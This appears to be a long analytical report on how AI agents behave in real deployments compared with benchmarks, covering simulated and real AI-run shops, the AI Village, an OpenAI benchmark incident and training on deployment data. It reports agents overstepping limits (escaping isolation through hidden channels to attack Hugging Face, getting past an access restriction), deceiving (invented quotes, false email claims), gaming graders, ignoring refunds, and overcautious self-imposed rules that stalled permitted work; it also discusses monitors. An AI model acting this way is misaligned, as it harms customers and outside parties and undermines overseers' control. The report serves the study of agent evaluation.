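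Nobody has published comparable figures for long-running deployments. AI Digest could produce them for the Village by splitting the logs into sections, mixing these with sections from benchmark runs, and giving them all to the same kind of detector. If agents on the open internet look as natural as ChatGPT traffic, that would be a strong argument for the method. They may not, because a prompt that sets a new goal every Monday and a group chat full of other AI models don't look much like ordinary work.

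OpenAI has also tried replay on agents, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been risky, so a second model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one imitated record mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code from the day of the original work, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge who couldn't tell the records apart would be wrong 50% of the time. This brings replay closer to long-running deployment, although each test still covers only the work that follows a single request.

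### One simulated shop and two real ones

Shopkeeping is the best available case for comparing deployment findings with benchmark results, because Andon Labs has tested it both ways. In its benchmark, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Project Vend followed, to test how the simulation would carry over to a real shop.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers ask for refunds. Each model's score is its average final balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year, and even the best models reach only a small fraction of that.

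*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive form of the test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other under false names. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That would be about 18% of the human estimate, but the two figures aren't comparable if the estimate assumes a machine without these rivals.

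TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 price truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Across six runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

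Project Vend's first phase produced nearly the opposite behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in Anthropic's office shop, mainly because it was too obliging. It gave discounts and free items, ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The cube had started as a joke request, but the agent enthusiastically took up "specialty metal items" and priced them without checking what they cost. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

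The agent also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

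The agent did some of the work well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products, took up an employee's suggestion to accept pre-orders, and refused requests for dangerous items. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but thought better tools and prompts could fix many of the failures. A second phase, with newer models and a changed set-up, made a profit.

Similar failures occurred beyond that one office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers the company's real deployments up to that point and reports that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and managed small tasks, but they struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent offered customers happy-hour credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

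Agents were ruthless in the simulation and kind in the real world, but the evidence doesn't show that the setting caused this difference, because almost everything else differed too. Opus 5 is more than a year newer than Sonnet 3.7. Andon Labs has at times told the simulated shopkeeper to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, while the published part of the Project Vend prompt contains only an instruction to make profits. Project Vend's customers were Anthropic employees who kept asking for discounts in a chat, whereas the simulated customers could do little about an unanswered email. A real customer can also complain to the payment company or warn other people, so a strategy that scores well in the simulation might fail in a real shop.

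Project Vend was partly simulated. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, is closer to an ordinary business. It opened on 10 April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of turning a profit.

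The agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also got employees' schedules wrong and ordered far too many toilet seat covers. A New York Times reporter found that the store had empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026).

The Retail Owners Institute relays press reports that the store had made $2,000 in sales, probably within its first two weeks. Assuming its two full-time employees earn $20 an hour, their wages for two weeks come to $3,200, before rent and stock. Many new shops lose money at first, so this isn't yet a failure. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The store's accounts for April to July would show whether it made one.

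Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thinks that the agent can do each task of running a store separately but may lack "a strategic element". If he is right, a benchmark made of separate tasks would overstate the agent's ability to run a store. Vending-Bench 2 should be less prone to this because it scores a whole year of running a business, but it doesn't include a shop window, so it can't test whether an agent would leave one empty.

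The store's income doesn't reflect only the model's skill, either. Some customers come because an AI runs the place. The agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from its 13th day, that novelty "brings people in once". People also do much of the work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the attendants and guarantees their pay, and that the company's businesses use a lead agent with several others working under it. The agent told Sherwood News about a board of advisers at Andon Labs who "help with certain things". Without a record of that help, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the agent.

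A same-model comparison would compare Andon Market's results with Sonnet 4.6's score on Vending-Bench 2, not Opus 5's. Even then, it would compare one shop with five simulated runs. The comparison would be more informative if Andon Labs also gave $100,000 and a similar lease to a person with some retail experience.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI Digest's staff later argued that many of these dynamics had been visible in the Village for quite a while and could have been predicted from it. If they are right, this is an important argument for long-running deployment, because the benchmark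 went badly wrong in a way its operators had not expected.

The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

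METR thinks the benchmark contributed to the agents' behaviour. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task and began to look for ways to cheat. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. The agents also wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their actions, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the grading worked. They recognised that this was outside their assignment, but joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

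AI Digest's article lists 14 features of the incident and looks for each of them in the Village. Seven comparisons matter most here.

| Feature of the incident | What the Village had shown |
|---|---|
| One agent took charge and handed out work | Several agents had appointed themselves leader |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | They often did, with occasional refusals |
| Agents tried to cheat the scoring | o3 had cheated on a personality test and GPT-5.5 at the word game Wordle |
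| Agents left their assigned task for other projects | GPT agents had left an election to run its infrastructure |
| Impossible tasks led to rule-breaking | Not seen, even when the goal was to reduce global poverty |
| Agents risked their own task for the group | Not seen |
| Isolated agents built a hidden channel | Could not arise, since the agents have an open chat |

The first four rows support the claim. Someone who had followed the Village would have known that agents organise themselves, accept each other's instructions and sometimes cheat. The evidence in the last three rows is weaker or points the other way. METR regards impossible tasks as a main cause, and the Village's agents had stayed within bounds when they received such tasks. A forecaster relying only on the Village might well have expected OpenAI's agents to give up and stay within bounds too.

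The set-ups differ enough to explain this. The Village has 27 agents on 27 different models, always runs them with safeguards against hacking, and gives them an address where they can ask staff for help. OpenAI's agents were many copies of two models, had no such address, and ran with some safeguards switched off. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. AI Digest suggests that the Village's agents don't get desperate because nobody rewards them for success. It could test this by giving two groups of fresh instances an impossible goal and telling only one group that their scores will decide whether they stay in the Village. That would test the effect of a threat in the prompt, but not of having learned from rewards in training.

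Hindsight is also a problem, as AI Digest concedes. The Village has produced so many logs that its staff could find an example of almost anything. If any given kind of agent behaviour had an 80% chance of appearing in the logs, whether or not it was related to the incident, someone who searched for 14 features would expect to find about 11. A list of matches is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how many matches an unrelated incident would get. A fairer test would be to have people who don't know the Village list the features of several real and invented incidents, and then have staff search the logs for all of them.

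A forecast also has to be made before the event. AI Digest's article cites no earlier statement that isolated agents were likely to find each other, or that a group of them might attack an outside company. OpenAI's records would have been a better basis for such a forecast. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack.

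METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because the agents had used the main message board, so METR can't say much about why the other agents never joined. The 700 attackers also can't be treated as 700 independent observations, because more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack within a short time, which looks much more like one event that spread than hundreds of separate decisions.

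AI Digest's claim therefore holds for several of the individual behaviours, but not for the incident as a whole. The Village had shown that these behaviours could occur, but not that they would combine, how likely this was, or which conditions would cause it. The incident also makes benchmarks and long-running deployments harder to tell apart. OpenAI thought it was running a benchmark, but the benchmark became a long-running deployment once the agents could run for days and influence each other through a shared system.

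### A fair comparison

To find out whether benchmarks or earlier deployments predict what agents will do, researchers would have to make forecasts from each and then check them in the field. Nobody has done this for agents that run for weeks. A test with small vending machines could work as follows.

1. *Keep the agent the same.* The simulated and the real shops use the same version of the model, the same scaffold and the same prompt. The prompt needs particular care, because "do whatever it takes" in one setting and "run a good shop" in the other would ruin the comparison.
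2. *Choose outcomes that exist in both settings.* Profit is one, measured as a share of what a competent person earns in the same setting. Others are the share of valid refund requests that the agent pays and the share of its messages to suppliers that contain a false statement.
3. *Record the forecasts first.* The benchmark results give one forecast for each outcome. The previous model's results in real shops give a second, which amounts to assuming no change. People who have watched earlier deployments write down a third. An outside body stores all of them, with their margins of error, before the shops open.
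4. *Run several shops.* Two models each manage the same six sites for a month, starting with an empty memory. Three sites, chosen at random, begin with one model and three with the other, so that neither always inherits customers who have got used to discounts. A person runs a few similar sites for comparison.
5. *Log all help.* Staff follow a written rule for when to step in and record every intervention.
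6. *Score everything.* People who don't know which model ran which shop apply the same definitions to the simulated and the real records. They publish every forecast, including those for outcomes that barely changed.

The comparison needs about six sites at minimum. If the models were equally good, the one with the higher benchmark score would still earn more at all six sites one time in 64, or 1.6% of the time. With three sites this would happen one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck.

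The third step checks whether the benchmark predicts better than the observers do, or than assuming the new model will behave like the previous one. Suppose the benchmark predicts that 4% of the agent's messages to suppliers will contain a false statement, the previous model's rate was 1%, and the observers guess 2%. If the real rate is 1.5%, the benchmark is off by a factor of 2.7, the assumption of no change by 1.5, and the observers by 1.3. One outcome proves little, but if the same ranking held across 20 outcomes and several models, a company would get better predictions from the observers than from the benchmark.

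Real suppliers and customers would bear some of the burden of such a study. Staff can still block a false message before it goes out, as long as they don't tell the agent anything that would change its later behaviour and they score the run as if the message had been sent.

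## Correcting instructions, tools and tests after a failure

When an agent fails in a deployment, developers can often correct it without retraining the model. They can rewrite the prompt, improve a tool, edit the agent's memory or require a person's approval for certain actions. They see the effect within days and can easily undo the change if it makes things worse.

A careful correction has four steps:

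1. *Diagnose the failure.* Find out whether the model, the memory, a tool or an instruction was at fault.
2. *Change one thing.*
3. *Rerun the situation.* Start several copies of the agent from the state just before the failure, some with the change and some without it.
4. *Watch for side effects.* Count the behaviour that the change should reduce, and also the behaviour that it should leave alone.

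Faults are hard to diagnose because different ones can look the same in the logs. In the first phase of Project Vend, for example, the shop agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Researchers could test four explanations for the losses on copies of the agent.

| Possible fault | What would point to it | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Copies charge enough once the stock list displays the purchase price | Always display the price |
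| Memory | Copies charge enough on the day of purchase but not a week later | Store prices outside the agent's notes |
| Instruction | Copies charge enough once the prompt requires a profit margin | Add the requirement |
| Model | Copies know the price and the rule, but give in when a customer pleads | Require approval, or use another model |

If the agent is harming people, staff should stop it first and do this work afterwards.

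### Project Vend's second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also rewrote the shop agent's instructions and gave it new tools, but they didn't train a model for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Keep track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries |
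| Purchase prices always visible in the stock list | Stop sales at a loss |
| A web browser and deeper search | Check prices and delivery terms, and compare suppliers |
| Payment links | Collect a customer's money before ordering |
| Required research before answering a product request | Stop low prices and unrealistic delivery dates |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive | Set targets and restrain discounts |
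| A third agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | Let the shop agent concentrate on food and drink |

A person still had to check each purchase, because the shop agent had no way to pay for anything itself.

After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

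The fall in discounts could therefore have left the shop no better off. Anthropic hasn't published the underlying counts, but suppose the shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 in a month, at a total cost of $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would be 20 × $2 + 30 × $10 = $340. Anyone judging the new chief executive, Cash, would need the total cost of discounts and refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash.

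A second agent is a poor check on the first if the same request persuades both. Cash ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

The shop agent now had to look up a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. The agent quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Clothius also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its separate role. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, helped by Andon Labs' purchase of a laser engraver.

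By late 2025 the business was usually profitable. According to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart, it made large losses in April and May, then a profit every week from October. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, so these profits don't show that the shop could have run without human help.

The agents also remained easy to mislead. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. The shop agent believed this and eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the company's real chief executive.

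### Which change made the shop profitable

Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases, because it kept altering the set-up throughout. This was sensible for making the shop work, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. Sonnet 4.5 joined the AI Village on 30 September 2025, and the shop's steady profits began in October. If the shop switched to the new model at about the same time, the switch may explain much of the improvement, but Anthropic doesn't say when it happened.

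Even a dated history of successive changes can be misleading, because a better model may make better use of a tool. Suppose the shop's average weekly profit would have been as follows.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$200 | −$100 |
| New model | −$50 | $150 |

The two changes together are worth $350 a week. If Anthropic had added the tools first, they would appear to be worth $100 and the model $250. If it had changed the model first, the model would appear to be worth $150 and the tools $200. Researchers would have to run all four combinations to see that each change makes the other more valuable.

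A full comparison of the seven changes in the earlier table, the new model and the rewritten instructions would need 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Starting with the final set-up and removing one change at a time would take only ten set-ups, including the complete one. Anthropic had shops in San Francisco, New York and London by then, so it could have run a separate instance in each and removed the chief executive from one of them for a month.

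The customers changed too. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have reduced discounts whichever set-up was in use. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases. This comparison is fairer because the same newcomers tried to trick both. It still can't separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

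### The AI Village's emails

AI Digest twice had to correct how its agents emailed strangers. According to its timeline, it asked the agents on 20 October 2025 to reduce global poverty and on 3 November to create a popular puzzle game. These goals led the Claude agents to attempt roughly 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, including testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. Tekofsky found that GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar inventions and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones.

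Tekofsky's report on the emails, published on 21 November, was mainly about whether the agents were lying. AI Digest didn't yet forbid the agents to write to strangers. Over Christmas it set them the goal of random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) then reconstructed the episode from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, showing that Opus 4.5 had thanked two other well-known programmers that morning and was already looking for a fourth. Other agents were sending similar messages. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes a Village summary that mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and complaints from two more programmers.

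Willison thought AI Digest's November report had missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them email strangers without a person reviewing the messages. The email to Pike supports his argument. It described Pike's career in detail and stated that an AI had written it, so a correction aimed only at false claims would probably have let it through and left Pike just as angry.

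After the complaints, AI Digest told the agents, in their prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited emails. In a reply that Willison reproduces, Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, concedes that the team should probably have done this during the poverty goal. Willison at first wanted AI Digest to disable the agents' email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could open another account, so it would need an instruction as well.

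AI Digest later required agents to request approval before contacting people. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated how much their messages would benefit the recipient, or didn't consider the benefit at all. An instruction to send only worthwhile messages would have relied on the same judgement that had already failed.

### Agents that held back too much

The December agents responded to the complaints by designing consent procedures and a prototype platform where people could opt in to receiving kindness. In the summer of 2026, the new GPT-5.6 agents went further and imposed limits on themselves that AI Digest hadn't asked for.

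GPT-5.6 Luna joined the Village on 9 July with the goal of building relationships with AI agents outside it. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a profile that a language model wrote, describes how the agent got approval to post one public message to each of six outside projects. Nobody replied, and it never followed up. It then decided to act only on a new, explicit invitation with a defined scope and stopping point, and waited for weeks. When it received automated reminders that it was idle, it answered that it was "enforcing the consent boundary for my assigned goal".

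AI Digest's rule lets agents contact outside AIs without approval, although a public post that people will read is a less clear case. When a staff member asked whether waiting was the best approach, Luna conceded that some of the waiting was not, promised to prepare more, and kept waiting.

GPT-5.6 Terra's goal was to maximise views on its own YouTube channel. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that the model published its first short video on the first day and had only three after about four months. By November the goal in its memory was to maximise "legitimate, sustainable views", though AI Digest hadn't used either adjective. According to the same notes, the model was to hold off on publishing, promotion and outreach until some specific event triggered them.

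A simple count of activity would have missed the problem, because Terra had made 96,768 computer actions in 690 active hours. According to the profile, Terra also objected to idleness reminders dozens of times a day, but this seems inconsistent with Terra's count of 392 chat messages in 89 days, or about four a day. The profile's claim may be exaggerated, or Terra may have recorded most of its objections outside the chat.

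The December instruction may have contributed to this passivity. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows a third agent whose notes include "No unsolicited human outreach". But other models worked under the same rule without becoming so passive, and a rule about contacting strangers gives Terra no reason to stop posting videos. Something about the GPT-5.6 models probably matters too, and the cautious rules that the agents saved in their memories may also have contributed.

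The November records are weaker evidence of excessive caution than they seem. By then the Village was taking a census of the world's AI agents, and two lead agents had told Luna's room to do nothing until they assigned work. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* describes an older model that was also on "silent standby" under a lead agent. Luna's waiting in the summer and Terra's long gap between videos are better evidence because they began before this arrangement.

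To find out why Luna held back from outreach, AI Digest could give fresh copies of Luna the same goal and simulated outside agents to contact. Only half of these copies would have the outreach rule in their prompt. Another group would start from Luna's July memory, with the rules Luna made for itself removed. If the fresh copies made contact normally under the outreach rule, Luna's accumulated notes would be the likely cause. If they held back even without the rule, rewording it would do little.

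AI Digest could also tell the agents what they may do, for example that they may write to outside AI agents and follow up once. To judge the new wording, it would have to count useful contacts as well as unwanted ones, because an agent can avoid sending spam by contacting nobody. Caution can also be useful. When Luna reviewed a batch of ten records for the census, it noticed that none of the ten posts' authors matched the identities cited, and recommended leaving the records out.

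### OpenAI's paused model

In 2026, OpenAI paused its employees' use of an unreleased model after finding problems that its existing tests had missed. The model, described in OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past a restriction meant to prevent outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

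The conflicting instructions were a fault in the set-up as well as a test of the model's judgement. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they couldn't complete it, so the contradiction did no harm until a more persistent model was used. Developers should therefore repeat old tests whenever they change the model, even if they change nothing else.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better on long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even when each step looks acceptable alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

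Such a monitor has to be very accurate to be practical. If it reviews each session 200 times and raises a false alarm in 1% of reviews, it will needlessly interrupt about 87% of sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff rated the missed ones as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Since only luck prevented harm, the lack of harm is not a good reason to rate this miss as minor.

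OpenAI then restored limited internal access and says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the post. The evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but thin, because OpenAI published no counts and tested the safeguards on incidents it had already studied. The safeguards also covered only one kind of use, and in the same month agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face.

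### Turning an incident into a test

OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on tests derived from incidents also made it behave more safely in actual use. OpenAI doesn't publish the tests, but the Village's emails show how researchers could build one.

The researchers would restore an agent's memory from before the first email, including the charity's refusal and the other agent's claim that it counted as "social proof". A simulated mail service would accept messages without delivering them. The researchers would then ask the agent to promote the screening tool to 20 charities and count the emails with unsupported claims. Twenty emails should be enough for a gradual drift into false claims to appear, as it did in the puzzle campaign.

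The test must first reproduce the failure with the old set-up. OpenAI warns that a replay won't always lead to the same action, partly because models behave randomly and researchers can't perfectly reconstruct the original environment. A few replays without the failure may therefore be no evidence that it has been fixed. The table applies the calculation behind the rule of three to replays, assuming they are independent.

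| Failure rate with the old set-up | Chance of 10 clean replays if nothing improved | Clean replays needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

When a failure is rare, researchers can save time by testing the monitor separately on logs of the original incident, so that every test includes the failure. This shows whether the monitor would have detected it, but not whether the agent would now behave differently.

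A good test also includes variations on the incident. If Anthropic had only told its shop agents not to trade onion futures, they would have passed a test about onion futures but might still have agreed to a similar contract on film box-office receipts, which the same law forbids. The test should also include an ordinary order for onions that the agents should accept, since refusing every request involving onions would show little understanding of the law.

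Developers who also train the model on its past failures should keep some incidents out of the training. Otherwise, good results may show only that the model has learned to handle the cases it was trained on.

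## Training models on deployment data

Developers can use what they learn from a deployment to improve prompts and tools, which helps only the agents that receive them. They can also use it to change a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Changing the weights affects every instance of the model, including those doing unrelated work, and developers can't remove one part of the change the way they can delete a line from a prompt.

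Deployment data can affect model weights in four ways. Developers can train the model on good examples from the logs, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or reward it based on the results of its work with real users. They can also publish transcripts, which may end up in the training data of later models.

### The training objective

Reinforcement learning for language models usually tries to maximise

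E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *x* is a situation, *y* is the model's response and *r* is the reward, so the first term is the average reward. The second term penalizes the model in training (π) for moving away from the starting model (π₀). The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Deployment data can enter this formula in three places. It can supply the situations, such as real requests from users. It can supply the reward, often through a second model trained to predict users' reactions. It can also affect the starting model, if developers first train that model on logged examples.

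The penalty doesn't correct a bad reward. For a given situation, the formula reaches its maximum when each response has a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). As an invented example, suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its replies and is candid in the rest, and users' feedback gives flattery a reward 0.5 higher than candour.

| β | Flattering replies after training |
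|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

A high β keeps flattery down, but it would hold back a useful change with the same advantage in reward just as much.

### Examples from logs

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers choose passages in which the agent or a person did well, cut or rewrite the mistakes, and train the model to produce each good action from what came before it. They don't need a reward, but they need to check that the model could have known what whoever wrote the example knew.

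Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a customer-support agent for a referral programme (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026). They checked 8,680 factual claims in replies by human operators and found that the agent's sources fully supported only 74.8% of them. Many of the other claims were probably true, because operators could see customer records that the agent couldn't. But an agent that imitates such replies learns to state facts it can't check.

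The team had a model rewrite the operators' replies to contain only supported claims. An agent trained on the rewritten replies met the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases. Another agent, trained on selected runs by GPT-5.5 with the same tools, did so in 80.4%. The selected runs probably worked better because they showed how to find the information as well as what to say.

Good examples can also leave out recovery from mistakes. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, warns that demonstrations may not cover the states an agent reaches after a wrong action. Long deployments contain many such states. A researcher could start from the AI Village's search for o3's non-existent contact list and write a recovery that no agent made, in which the agent searches its mailbox, finds no trace of the list and deletes the entry from its memory.

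### Preference pairs from corrections

When a user corrects a reply, the correction says something about what a better reply would have been. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such corrections in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of user messages, the user tried again with some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The team turned the corrections into training data in four steps:

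1. Find a reply that the user then corrected.
2. Have a model rewrite the reply using the correction.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and filter out low-quality data.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

For the last step they used *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]).

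Here *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ is the original, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The comparison with π₀ serves the same purpose as the penalty in the general objective. Jin and colleagues also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's earlier conversations.

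Filtering raised the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 to 23.4 percentage points, so some of the benefit may reflect the reward model's preferences rather than the users'. The corrections also helped, because a version that rewrote replies without seeing the corrections scored 46.3% on that test, compared with 52.0% for the version that saw them. Training on the rewrites without the rejected originals also did worse. In a small human study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 72.6% of the time, but they were judging replies to other people's requests.

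*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains on the original reply without rewriting it. The method calculates how probable each word of the reply is, then recalculates it with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the surplus words become less probable once the complaint is in the prompt, so training discourages them.

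One study trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts in maths and coding. The study didn't test the models with live users.

Both methods depend on frequent corrections, which long deployments rarely have. If AI Digest kept messaging the Village's agents at its June 2026 rate, a year would yield at most about 200 corrections.

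### Reinforcement learning on live use

The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Serve the current version to users and record billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights.
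4. Run a set of benchmarks, and release the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle is short so that nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Feedback on an older version would be a less reliable guide, because the behaviour it describes may already have changed in the newer one.

In a randomised test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and they don't say whether the reward included the first two measures. If it did, the test shows that training improved what it was rewarded for, but provides little independent evidence that users were better off.

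They argue for training on live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Another problem with simulation, Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, is that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently as a result.

Meta published a more detailed test with a simpler signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal was the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the Love reward.

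| Weight of the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, so it doesn't directly measure what users achieved. But the score fell as users gave more hearts, and the most visible change in the responses was a more cheerful tone. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model with the highest weight on these Love reactions began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving.

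Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. That difference is large enough to be convincing. The 9.7% increase is less certain, because Han and colleagues calculated its significance as if every message were independent, although one user can send many. If correlation between messages from the same user raised the variance by just 17%, the increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

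In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents on whatever happens after each action, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judge model votes on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and extracts a hint if the response contains a usable correction. They report that, in tests with simulated users, a personal agent adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

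### Published transcripts

The fourth route needs no access to the model. Someone publishes transcripts, a developer's web crawler collects them, and a later model learns to predict their text along with the rest of its training data. The publisher can't control whether the developer keeps the text or what a model learns from it.

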